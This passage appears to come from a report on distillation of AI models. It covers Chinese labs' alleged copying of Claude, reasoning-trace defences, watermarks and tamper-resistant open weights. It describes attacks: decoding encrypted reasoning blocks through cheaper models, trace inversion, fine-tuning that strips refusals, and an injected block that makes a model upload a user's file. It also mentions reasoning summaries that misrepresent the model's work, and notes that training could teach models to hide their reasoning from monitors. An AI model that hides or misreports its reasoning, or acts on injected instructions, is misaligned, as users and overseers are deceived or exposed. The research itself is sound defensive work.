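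The first disclosure met with scepticism. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, noted that Anthropic had itself paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement has no bearing on whether the campaigns took place, though it may make the complaint look hypocritical. It matters more that Anthropic had not announced a lawsuit against the three laboratories, since a court could have tested the evidence.

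The US government supported the main accusation in September 2026, when an NSA, CISA and FBI advisory on *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies advised providers to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions with far more traffic than one customer would need. They also described distillers that switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks them.

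This is only a partial check on the companies' claims, because the agencies may have relied on the companies' data. The advisory also lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both came out after that period, and R1 had already been released in January 2025. DeepSeek's later versions of V3 might explain why the advisory names these two models, but the stated period would still be wrong.

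Chinese laboratories probably did collect Claude's answers on a large scale, as Anthropic alleges. Three American companies reported similar methods, and Anthropic's account includes many details that the laboratories could contradict if they were false. Anthropic's totals are less certain. They are best read as a minimum, since they leave out undetected campaigns and conversations that laboratories bought from resellers. But resellers mix traffic from different customers, so Anthropic may have attributed some exchanges to the wrong laboratory.

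The September disclosure of about 190 million exchanges shows that the controls had not stopped large-scale copying by the summer of 2026. The February figure was 16 million, but the increase doesn't show that the controls became less effective, because Anthropic was also getting better at detecting campaigns and the two disclosures cover different laboratories and periods.

### How much did Chinese models gain?

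People who agree that the campaigns took place still disagree about how much the campaigns contributed to Chinese AI. The NSA, CISA and FBI take the strongest position. They infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of the six companies' model development. They also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data.

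Mahmood testified to the House Select Committee in April 2026 that R1 was a product of distillation, and cited a paper in which DeepSeek wrote about using external data. That alone doesn't show that DeepSeek used a competitor's answers, because external data can come from many places.

Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the Silverado Policy Accelerator, an American think tank, more modestly calls distillation "part of the reason" for the rapid progress of Chinese models. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, which quotes him, argues for sanctions but concedes that outsiders can't easily measure how much a campaign improves a model, and that the gain probably varies with the skill and the laboratory.

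Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute on the AI industry, said the accusations reflected anxiety about losing technological dominance and noted that companies throughout the industry use distillation (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, in the Chinese newspaper Global Times). The second point is true but doesn't answer the complaint about fake accounts. SenseTime was also among the laboratories that Anthropic accused three months later. Alibaba had not replied to Global Times when the article appeared, and DeepSeek had not immediately responded to Reuters in February.

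The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a company gained, and the counts combine different activities. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Alibaba used Claude to help build its own training systems as well as to produce training data, and Moonshot used it partly to serve customers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that none of the disclosures measures how much the Chinese AI industry as a whole depends on distillation.

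Anthropic reports that in its own experiments, distillation using fewer exchanges than the laboratories had collected significantly improved coding, reasoning and tool use. This is the most relevant evidence for a large effect, but Anthropic doesn't say how large the gains were or what the student models could do beforehand.

Benchmarks can't settle the matter either. According to ASIS International, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned in a memo that distilled models may appear comparable to the originals on select benchmarks. If so, the copies could be less capable than their scores suggest, and American companies would have lost less of their lead than it seems. According to Just Security, Chinese models have trailed the best American models by about seven months on average since 2023. Laboratories that depended on copying would be expected to lag, but so would laboratories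 that worked independently with far fewer chips. The United States has about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power and China has 14%, according to the same article.

The laboratories' conduct is better evidence that the answers were valuable to them. MiniMax changed its plans within a day to collect from a newer model, and Alibaba kept a second pool of accounts ready. But a company would do this just to save a few months, so their persistence doesn't show that they needed Claude to build similar models. A laboratory could test this by training the same model with and without the collected answers. The accused companies are in the best position to make that comparison but have little reason to publish it.

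## Does hiding or altering a model's reasoning prevent copying?

A provider that can't stop rivals from buying its model's answers can still try to make those answers less useful for training. Most of these efforts target the reasoning trace, which distillers value because it contains the method as well as the answer.

If a student model is trained only on the answer 17 × 24 = 408, it has one fact to copy. A reasoning trace might show the steps 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68 and 340 + 68 = 408, and the student can apply the same steps to other numbers. A trace of several thousand tokens also gives the student far more text to learn from than a ten-token answer.

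Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, compared training models on another model's answers alone with training them on its answers and full reasoning traces. They used outputs from DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model that shows its traces. One of the models they trained, the small open-weight Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, initially scored 28.3% on JEEBench, a set of hard problems in physics, chemistry and mathematics. Its score fell to 21.6% when trained on R1's answers alone, but rose to 43.7% when trained on the answers with full traces.

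Anthropic, OpenAI and Google no longer return readable reasoning traces through their APIs. Customers get the answer, an encrypted block containing the trace, and often a summary of the reasoning.

### Encrypted reasoning blocks

Providers send the block because the model may need its earlier reasoning later in the conversation. To avoid storing every trace, they let the customer's program keep the block and send it back with the next message. The provider then decrypts it for the model. Each block carries a tag, computed with a secret key, that lets the provider reject it if someone has altered it.

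*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) found that this check was too narrow. The tag showed that the provider had made the block, but not which customer, conversation or model it was made for. Each provider appeared to use a single key for all its blocks, so a customer could usually send one model's block to another model from the same company. The researchers sent blocks from strong models such as Claude Opus 4.8 to cheaper ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5, and got the cheaper model to write out the reasoning inside. Providers had trained their strongest models to refuse such requests, but the cheaper ones had weaker safeguards. Anthropic's Fable 5 was an exception, because the other Claude models could not read its blocks.

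The provider's server used the key for the attacker, so nobody had to extract it. Unitree had made a similar mistake with the G1's Bluetooth keys.

To test the method, the team gave each source model 120 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and compared the length of each recovered trace with the number of reasoning tokens the provider had reported. In a blog post on the work, Panfilov and colleagues report a median ratio of 1.00 at all three providers, with 82% to 89% of traces within 5% of their full length. The researchers had no original traces, so they couldn't check whether the wording matched. But the recovered text was about five times as long as the official summaries and contained details they left out.

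The method was also cheap to repeat. Reading 10,000 traces of 12,000 tokens each would have cost about $720 at Haiku's list price. A provider that monitored only its strongest model for extraction would have missed it, because the request that revealed the reasoning went to Haiku, a cheaper model.

The flaw also exposed customers' private data. Programmers often publish records of their sessions with AI agents, and many of these records still contain the encrypted blocks. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 such records from public sites and decoded 315,320 blocks. They found 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials, including 62 API keys and 33 passwords from real users' sessions. Much of the personal information belonged to invented people in benchmark tests, but in the genuine sessions, 64 of 704 private items appeared nowhere in the visible conversation. Secrets often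 got into the blocks when a user asked the agent to clean up a record before publishing it, because the agent's hidden reasoning listed what to remove and the user couldn't see that list.

The cryptographer Matthew Green told the providers in May 2026 that blocks could move between conversations, but they did not at first acknowledge a security problem. After the second report they acted quickly, and by August the attacks no longer worked. Providers have since tied blocks to the session and model that produced them, so a block sent elsewhere fails the check, but this does not protect traces that people had already decoded.

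Secrets are still not safe in the repaired blocks. The model has to read its earlier reasoning to continue a conversation, so an attacker can try to get the same model to reveal it. This is harder than extracting it through a weaker model, because the attacker now has to get past the stronger model's own training and the provider's filters.

### Rebuilding the reasoning from summaries

Even if nobody can open the block, a copier still has the answer and the summary. Zhang and colleagues used these to write substitute traces, a method they call trace inversion. It has three stages:

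1. The copier collects full traces from an open-weight model and has another model summarise them in the style of the target's summaries. The copier then trains an inversion model to turn a question, answer and summary back into a full trace.
2. The copier sends new questions to the target model and passes its answers and summaries to the inversion model, which writes a plausible trace for each.
3. The copier trains a student on these invented traces together with the target's answers.

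The target was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, and 10,000 queries to it cost $173.28. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 52.4% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, after training on the inverted traces, compared with 16.4% after training on GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries. On JEEBench, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 31.6% after training on inverted traces and 19.7% after training on traces from the weak open-weight model that supplied the inversion model's examples.

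These comparisons make the method look better than it was, because the alternative training made the students worse. Before any of this training, Llama scored 42.1% on MATH500 and Qwen scored 28.3% on JEEBench. Training on inverted traces therefore raised those scores by 10.3 and 3.3 percentage points, respectively.

| What the student trained on | Llama on MATH500 | Qwen on JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
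| Nothing further | 42.1% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 13.0% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries | 16.4% | 1.6% |
| The weak model's own traces | 48.8% | 19.7% |
| Inverted traces, using the weak model | 48.3% | 31.6% |
| R1's own traces | 59.6% | 43.7% |
| Inverted traces, using R1 | 52.4% | 43.7% |
| Inverted traces, using R1 but no summaries | 47.2% | 41.6% |

R1 is about as good as GPT-5.4 mini on these tests. A copier who had R1 could do as well or better by training on R1's traces without using GPT-5.4 mini. Inversion should be most useful when the target is much better than any model whose traces the copier can read, which is also the case that worries providers most. The results with the weak model are closer to that case and are mixed. Qwen scored almost 12 points higher on JEEBench when trained on the inverted traces than on the weak model's own traces, while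 Llama did slightly worse on MATH500. None of the inverted traces from GPT-5.4 mini raised either student above its original score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

Qwen's score on MATH500, a mathematics benchmark, was 71.2% before any training. It fell to 67.0% with 5,000 queries but rose to 80.8% with 15,000, so a small trial may understate what a campaign with millions of exchanges could achieve.

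Inverted traces can be useful for training even if they don't match the real ones. When Zhang and colleagues attacked R1 itself, Llama scored 62.0% on MATH500 after training on inverted traces made without summaries, compared with 59.6% after training on R1's real traces. They think this is because R1's traces include dead ends, while the inversion model already has the answer and writes a cleaner path to it.

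A copier may not need to train an inversion model. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, had a small off-the-shelf model expand summaries of reasoning into traces. They trained the student model on these traces, then used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a step earlier tests had left out. Distillation then only has to get the student to solve a hard problem occasionally, because reinforcement learning makes successful attempts more frequent.

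With an open-weight teacher, students trained on expanded summaries did worse than students trained on full traces, but the gap on the harder mathematics tests almost disappeared after reinforcement learning. The team found similar results with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, using a variant of the encrypted-block attack to obtain both models' full traces. It couldn't make the same comparison for Gemini because Google had already blocked the attack.

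The student models had at most three billion parameters, and the tests covered only mathematics. If the result also holds for large models, tying the blocks to a session did more to protect customers' privacy than to prevent copying.

### Altering the reasoning

A provider could instead show customers the trace but alter it so that it makes poor training material. Researchers call this antidistillation.

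The best-known method, described in *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), changes how the teacher chooses each token. It uses a small stand-in for the copier's model to estimate how much each possible token would help a student learn, then makes the helpful tokens less likely. In simplified form,

p′(v) ∝ p(v) e^(−λu(v)),

where p(v) is the teacher's original probability for token v, u(v) is the token's estimated usefulness to a student, and λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and only the first is useful, with u = 1. If λ = 1, the probability of the first falls to about 0.36. The teacher still picks tokens that it considers plausible, but more often the ones that teach less.

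Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, tested whether altering a model's reasoning traces prevents copying, using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A student model trained on ordinary traces scored about 57%, and one trained on altered traces scored 34%. But a copier who expects the defence can estimate which traces help the student most and give them more weight in training than the useless ones, some of which just repeated one word. With this adjustment, the student reached 52%, so the defence lowered its score by only 5 points instead of 23. The copier in this test bought no extra answers and rewrote none of the traces, so a more determined copier might recover more.

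This protection also makes the service worse for honest customers. The teacher's accuracy fell from 87% to 82%, and it took 2.9 times as long to produce text. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) shows that the reasoning can switch between languages or break into meaningless fragments even when the final answer is right. Allouah and colleagues propose a faster method that blends the teacher's probabilities with those of a small model. It took 1.6 times as long as normal and left more readable traces, but a student that reweighted its training material still scored 49%.

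Reinforcement learning weakens antidistillation sampling too. When Javaheri and colleagues used settings that cut the teacher's accuracy by 10% and 30%, the student still almost caught up with one trained on clean traces. Only the strongest setting did lasting harm to the student, but it cut the teacher's accuracy by 86%, which would make the model impossible to sell.

Rewriting a finished trace avoids some of these drawbacks. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) had a second language model rewrite each trace to make it harder to learn from while keeping the answer correct. They also used a language model to search for the most effective rewriting instruction. Student accuracy dropped by up to 61.3%, to below 20% on both mathematics tests, while the teacher's accuracy rose.

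The teacher, which had 7 billion weights, improved because the rewriting model, which had about 120 billion, corrected its mistakes. A provider protecting its best model has no better model to do the rewriting, so it shouldn't expect the same improvement. Allouah and colleagues also studied trace rewriting and found that it could seriously reduce the quality of the traces.

Ma and colleagues tested two countermeasures, paraphrasing the traces and giving more weight to their informative steps, and both made the student model worse. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026), which alters the style of the traces, also found that an older paraphrasing program did not restore their value. These results are encouraging for providers, but both papers' paraphrasing tests are less demanding than an attack that rebuilds the reasoning and then adds reinforcement learning.

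Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, tried to make the defence harder to notice. Their method, TraceGuard, deletes sentences that begin with words such as "Wait" or "Hmm", in which a model often changes its plan or questions a result. The final answer stays the same, so the teacher loses no accuracy.

The strongest version of TraceGuard deleted up to 50 sentences per trace. A student's accuracy fell from 20.9% to 15.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 49.2% to 38.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. On MATH, antidistillation sampling lowered the student's accuracy about as much, but it also cut the teacher's accuracy from 66.9% to 60.0% or less. Hartman and colleagues measured how different the altered traces looked, but did not test a copier who knew about the deletions. Such a copier could have another model fill the gaps, which should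 be easier than expanding a short summary. The deletions also remove the sentences that show honest readers where the model had doubts.

Zhang and colleagues point out that a copier can also discard the altered reasoning trace and generate a new one from the answer. The provider can't prevent this by corrupting the answers, because its customers would receive them too.

### Watermarks that a copy inherits

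A provider can also leave its text useful for training but hide a watermark in it, then look for the watermark in suspected copies. A typical watermark uses a secret key to sort the possible next tokens into two groups, re-sorting them at each position. The model picks slightly more often from one group, which readers don't notice. A student model trained on enough of this text acquires the same preference, which the provider can test for with the key.

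Even a slight preference becomes clear over many tokens. Suppose an unrelated model picks from the favoured group half the time, while the suspected copy does so in 5,200 of 10,000 independent cases. The expected number is 5,000 with a standard deviation of 50, so the result is four standard deviations too high. Chance would produce a result that high only about once in 30,000 tests. (These figures are invented.)

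*TextSeal* (2026) found that student models trained on watermarked reasoning traces improved by 10 to 15 points on GSM8K, about as much as a student trained on unmarked traces. *Watermark Basins* (2026), which looks for marks in models that outsiders can only query, also found that student models learned as well from watermarked traces as from unmarked ones. Watermarking therefore doesn't prevent copying, but it may help a provider prove who did it.

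This kind of mark has to survive another company's training, unlike a fingerprint that a publisher puts directly into a model's weights. Ma and colleagues made their mark easier to learn by adding a secret association to 10% of the traces. To test for it, they prompted the student model with half of the association and checked whether it supplied the rest. With five queries per trial, they detected the mark in all 100 trials on one student, with no false alarms. On a smaller student, they detected it in 55% of trials with five queries and 99% with 20.

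Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, which is too high to accuse a company based on this test alone. Ma and colleagues also tried three ways of removing the mark. All three made the student less accurate but left the mark detectable. However, their copier didn't know what the mark was and trained on only one company's model. Laboratories in the 2026 copying campaigns collected answers from several companies' models, which could dilute any one mark.

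A watermark can pass to a student model that never sees the teacher's text. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) put a watermark into the scores a model gives to a student's answers. This matters because DeepSeek's accounts had used Claude as a grader. The watermark remained detectable after further training, though deliberate attempts to remove it weakened it more than that training did. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether watermarks survive trace inversion, in which the student learns from text the teacher didn't write.

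Panfilov and colleagues looked for signs of copying without relying on a watermark. They took the first 1% of Claude Opus 4.8's recovered reasoning on a problem, placed it at the start of the reasoning of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot, and let Kimi write the rest. On 29 of 30 problems, Kimi's visible answers shared more phrases with Claude's than they did without this opening. Inkling, another open-weight model, showed no comparable change. The result fits Anthropic's accusation that Moonshot trained on Claude's answers, but the researchers stress that it can't prove the accusation, because Kimi might have learned Claude's style from text that other people had published.

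### What users and researchers lose

Customers pay for reasoning tokens they can't read, so they rely on the provider's summary to understand how the model reached its answer. Panfilov and colleagues found summaries that misrepresented the reasoning. For one competition problem, the summary described Claude working through the geometry step by step, but the recovered trace began with Claude recognising the problem and stating its answer, before any calculation. The summary would have misled anyone using it to judge whether Claude had solved the problem. Some of the recovered GPT reasoning was barely legible, which a tidy summary would also hide.

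Encryption can also hide an attack from the person it targets. The team planted an instruction in an encrypted block and added the block to an unrelated conversation. When the user asked for a script to edit a presentation, the model wrote one that also uploaded the file to an attacker's server. Nothing in the earlier visible conversation would have warned the user. Tying blocks to their original session should prevent this version of the attack, but users still can't see what a block contains.

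Hiding reasoning deprives safety researchers outside the companies of evidence about how the most capable models think. While the flaw was open, these researchers could check ideas about hidden reasoning against real traces, including some that contained reasoning about how a test would grade the model. Panfilov and colleagues argue that more people would notice such behaviour if they could read the reasoning.

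However, hiding reasoning traces also has safety benefits. A model may reason about dangerous information that it leaves out of its answer. In one test, Claude's visible advice to carmakers was harmless, but the recovered trace described weaknesses that thieves exploit. If providers published every trace, they might train models to keep such material out of their reasoning. That training could teach models to conceal what they are considering, which would make the traces less useful for monitoring.

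Panfilov and colleagues suggest that providers consider publishing the reasoning of older models. Researchers could then study real reasoning traces while the newest models' reasoning stayed hidden. Rivals could also train on the older traces, but would learn less from them than from current ones.

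## Can a lock be built into published weights?

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the publisher can no longer control access to the model or filter its inputs and outputs, as *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) explains. Apart from the licence, any restriction has to be built into the weights, which users can change.

Researchers have tried to build three kinds of protection into published weights: barriers that block harmful abilities for everyone, locks that open only for authorised users, and marks that prove where a copy came from.

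### Why refusal training is shallow

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The developer then fine-tunes it, training it further on a much smaller set of examples. Some of these examples pair a dangerous request with a refusal.

Refusal training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, according to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). The model learns to open with something like an apology, which leads to the rest of the refusal, but the knowledge from pretraining stays in the weights.

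Such a small change is easy to reverse. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) note in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that a few steps of fine-tuning can remove refusal training. Each step adjusts the weights once, after a small batch of examples. A company can also weaken the refusals by accident when it fine-tunes a model for harmless work.

Developers can train a model so that its safety behavior extends beyond the opening words of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged training method that suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly as standard training, and the effect was still clear between the 20th and 100th tokens. This helps against attacks that get past the opening words, but it doesn't remove the underlying knowledge from the model.

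### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to prepare a model for fine-tuning attacks by simulating them during training. They called the method TAR. It starts by pushing the model's internal representation of hazardous text towards random noise, so that the model does little better than guess on hazardous subjects. The developer then repeats three steps:

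1. Fine-tune a temporary copy of the model for up to 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how much hazardous ability the copy has regained.
3. Adjust the original model so that the same attack would recover less, while keeping its performance on harmless text.

In symbols, the developer looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ₁ · E[L_tamper(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ).

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over many attacks. L_tamper is high when an attack has succeeded, L_retain is high when the model has lost useful abilities, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two losses. TAR evaluates the model after the attack, whereas ordinary safety training evaluates it as released, at θ.

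Tamirisa and colleagues first tried to make the attacker's prediction errors as large as possible, but the errors rose sharply for the first few steps of an attack and then fell. So they switched to entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Two equally likely tokens have an entropy of 0.69, while two tokens with probabilities of 99% and 1% have an entropy of 0.06. Training for high entropy after the attack leaves the attacker with a model that still spreads its probability over many tokens.

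The team tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta with eight billion weights. They used WMDP, a multiple-choice test that measures weapons-related knowledge indirectly and on which guessing scores 25%. The unprotected model scored 70.5% on the biosecurity questions, and TAR lowered this to 28.1%. After 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack, most of them 500 steps long, the TAR model's average score was 35.2%. Models protected with four other methods ended between 61.3% and 66.0%.

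This protection lowered the model's score on general knowledge from 67.3% to 54.7%. A version of TAR designed to protect refusals was much less effective. After fine-tuning, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for ordinary refusal training.

### What happened when others varied the attack

Qi's team repeated three of the attacks originally used to test TAR five times each, changing only the random order of the training data. The best run of each attack raised the biosecurity score above 60%, close to the unprotected model's score. An average over several runs understates the risk, because an attacker can keep the best result and discard the others.

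Tamirisa and colleagues traced part of the discrepancy to a software bug. Their test attacks had presented the data in orders already used in the model's protective training. After they fixed the bug, the protection was consistent for 500 steps but varied at 1,000. According to Qi and colleagues, the team had originally claimed resistance to 5,000 steps. In the corrected paper, the team claims resistance to only hundreds.

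Qi and colleagues also found that the attacks worked more reliably when run with a widely used training program than with TAR's own code. They recorded side effects that the original tests had missed. The protected model's score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, fell from 74.4% to 4.8%, and it often gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It also answered harmful requests on other subjects more often.

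Another method, RepNoise, reportedly kept a model refusing over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues shuffled the data and ran the attack five times. At two of the settings they tried, the worst result was almost the same as for an unprotected model.

Qi and colleagues compare claims about protected weights to the rating of a burglar-resistant safe. One common rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of tools for 15 minutes. Claims about protected weights would be more useful if they likewise specified the attacks and the amount of training they cover.

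In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) later ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models, five of which other researchers had specially protected. They tried 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack, and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's general knowledge score by no more than 10%. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means a full and convincing answer to a harmful request, every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. TAR reduced the worst score by 0.12, but the TAR model's general knowledge score was only 0.18 before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the unprotected model.

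Larger models were no safer. In a smaller test, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 after an attack that had taken its 8-billion-weight relative to 0.83.

The defences did better against a deliberately weak attack, limited to 64 steps and 2% harmful data. One of them, Booster, lowered Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07, once Hossain and colleagues had tuned its settings. As with DJI's no-fly zones, a lock that fails against a determined user may still stop a careless one, such as a company whose training data accidentally includes some harmful text.

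*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that attacks involving no further training can get round defences against fine-tuning, because those defences leave the harmful knowledge in the model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* makes the related point that tests covering only fine-tuning miss other attacks. *TamperTest* measures a model throughout an attack instead of only before and after it, which shows how quickly a safeguard weakens.

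### Filtering the training data

A developer doesn't need to hide knowledge that a model never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained some on ordinary text and others on text from which they had removed material related to biological threats.

Their strongest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder version sent some of the flagged documents to a small language model, which classified them as hazardous or not. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

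The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of hazard-related text. Earlier methods had lasted several hundred steps at most when outsiders attacked them. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly weakened a rival safeguard but restored none of the filtered models' missing knowledge.

But 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the 550 billion used to train the model. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a large amount, since anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run several thousand. Their whole set of attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such run costs about $50. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues treat 305 million tokens as enough to recover the lost ability, whereas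 O'Brien and colleagues present it as an amount the model withstood.

O'Brien and colleagues expect suitable training data to be a bigger obstacle than computing power. The WMDP data and tests cost over $200,000 to produce. If an attacker had to spend even a tenth of that on data, the $50 computing bill would be small by comparison. Data is a much smaller obstacle when it is already public.

Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of text, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering out the viral proteins made the larger models noticeably worse at predictions about them and left other abilities almost unchanged. Further training on the removed data restored nearly all of the lost performance, for less than $80 of computing time even on the largest model, which had three billion weights. The cost rose with model size,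 so filtering might be a more serious obstacle on much larger models.

### Did filtering make the model slower to learn?

A filtered model knows less about hazardous subjects when an attack begins, but it may still learn quickly. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, using the models from *Deep Ignorance*. They used the fact that different sets of weights can give the same answers but respond differently to training.

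In their test, the filtered model initially learned more slowly than the unfiltered one. After 293 updates, it answered 58.5% of the training questions correctly, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered model. When the team rewrote the filtered model's weights in an equivalent form, it reached 69.3%. The unfiltered model had seen all the hazardous text, but it learned more slowly than the filtered model after the team rewrote its weights in the opposite direction.

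Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or nothing to tamper resistance after accounting for the form of the weights. Their evidence is somewhat weaker than this conclusion. On questions outside the training set, the rewritten filtered model scored 54.0% and the unfiltered one 60.0%, so part of the gap remained. They ran each test only three times, and 293 updates is far fewer than the 10,000 steps in the original study. The result still shows that slow learning alone is poor evidence that a lock will hold.

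*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) describes a way for developers to defend a model by rewriting its weights so that it is harder to fine-tune but gives almost the same answers. This kind of lock leaves all the knowledge in the model, and an attacker can presumably rewrite the weights again.

### Suppressing knowledge during pretraining

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. They removed medical documents from the training text, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting medical text.

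They then counted how much medical text an attacker would need to make the model match an unfiltered one. For a model with about one billion weights, the attacker needed 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone and 2.09 million, or 20 times as many, after filtering with suppression. A standard method applied after pretraining raised the requirement only to 0.15 million. The advantage of adding suppression grew with model size, from about three times on the smallest model to 20 times on the largest.

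Suppression had little effect on general text prediction, though the largest model lost slightly more ability in biology than with filtering alone. The trend is encouraging, but an attacker would still need only about 0.01% as many tokens as the original training. Nobody else appears to have tested the method yet.

| Protection | Further training by the attacker | Share of pretraining tokens | Who tested it |
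|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered language model (*Deep Ignorance*) | 305 million tokens | About 0.06% | Its developers; Rosati and colleagues in a shorter test |
| Filtered protein models | Up to 1.4 billion tokens | About 0.4% | Maiwald and colleagues, on models they trained themselves |
| Filtering with suppression (*DETER*) | 2.09 million tokens | About 0.01% | Its developers |

These figures can't be used to rank the methods, because each team tested recovery differently. But in every case, an attacker who starts from the published weights spends far less than one who trains a model from scratch.

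### What filtering can't keep out

Someone can give a filtered model the missing information in a document or connect the model to a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer hazardous questions well when given the relevant passage. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of hazardous text, reduced this ability. No combination of safeguards withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied documents. The harm may be limited, since a person who has the document can read it without the model.

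Filtering also works better for withholding facts than for preventing behaviour. A model can't easily work out a specialised laboratory procedure it has never read about, but it can learn to be abusive from many kinds of text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is why filtering out toxic text has produced less durable results.

Filtering removes knowledge for everyone, including people with a good reason to use it. A publisher that wants to give only some users an ability needs a different kind of lock.

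### Models that work only for authorised users

Non-transferable learning trains a model to do well on approved inputs and badly on others. In simplified form, the training minimises

L = L_approved − λ · L_other,

where L_approved is the model's error on approved inputs, L_other is its error on the rest, and λ sets the strength of the restriction. Because of the minus sign, training rewards mistakes on unapproved inputs. The second term needs an upper limit, since the model could otherwise keep lowering L by making ever larger mistakes.

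*Non-Transferable Learning* (2021) reports tests on pictures of digits. In the most extreme case, a model trained normally on one style of digit recognized another style with 97.0% accuracy. After non-transferable learning, its accuracy on the second style was 14.7%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing.

A maker can turn this into a lock by adding a small pattern, called a patch, to the approved pictures during training. *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (2025) describes how the finished model then works on pictures that carry the patch but gives close to random answers on others. The patch serves as a password, and if every customer uses the same one, it has the same weakness as a fleet-wide key.

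The drop in accuracy from 97.0% to 14.7% without a patch shows what happens when a user leaves the weights unchanged. *Non-transferable Pruning* (2024) points out that earlier studies had mostly tested this situation and neglected fine-tuning, which is the obvious thing for an unauthorised user to try when the weights are published. The drop is therefore weak evidence about security, and it comes from the method's own developers.

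A publisher can also scramble the weights with a secret key. Suppose a model contains the weights 2, −3 and 5, and the key flips the signs of the second and third. The publisher releases 2, 3 and −5, which give useless answers until an authorised user applies the key again. A real scheme would change far more weights in less predictable ways.

In a simple scheme like this one, an authorised user can copy the restored weights from memory, as with the encrypted models in phone apps. An attacker without the key may be able to repair the scrambled weights by retraining them, as with NNSplitter.

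A maker can also tie the weights to a specific chip. It can derive the key from a secret stored in the chip, or from tiny manufacturing differences that make each chip behave slightly differently. A copy of the file then fails on any other machine. But each chip needs its own locked version of the model, so this suits a robot maker that installs the model itself better than a publisher that offers one file to everyone.

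Hardware locks also depend on how well the chip protects the weights once they are unlocked, for example by keeping them in a trusted execution environment (TEE). Breaking into one machine may be enough to expose weights that many others share, as with Tesla's driving model.

The digit results make it hard to compare the cost of breaking these locks with the cost of training a new model, because almost anyone can train a digit reader on an ordinary computer. The comparison would matter a great deal for a large language model. Experience with tamper-resistant models suggests that an attacker could repair a locked model for a small fraction of the original training cost, as long as the locked weights still contain most of what the model learned.

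### Fingerprints that identify a copy

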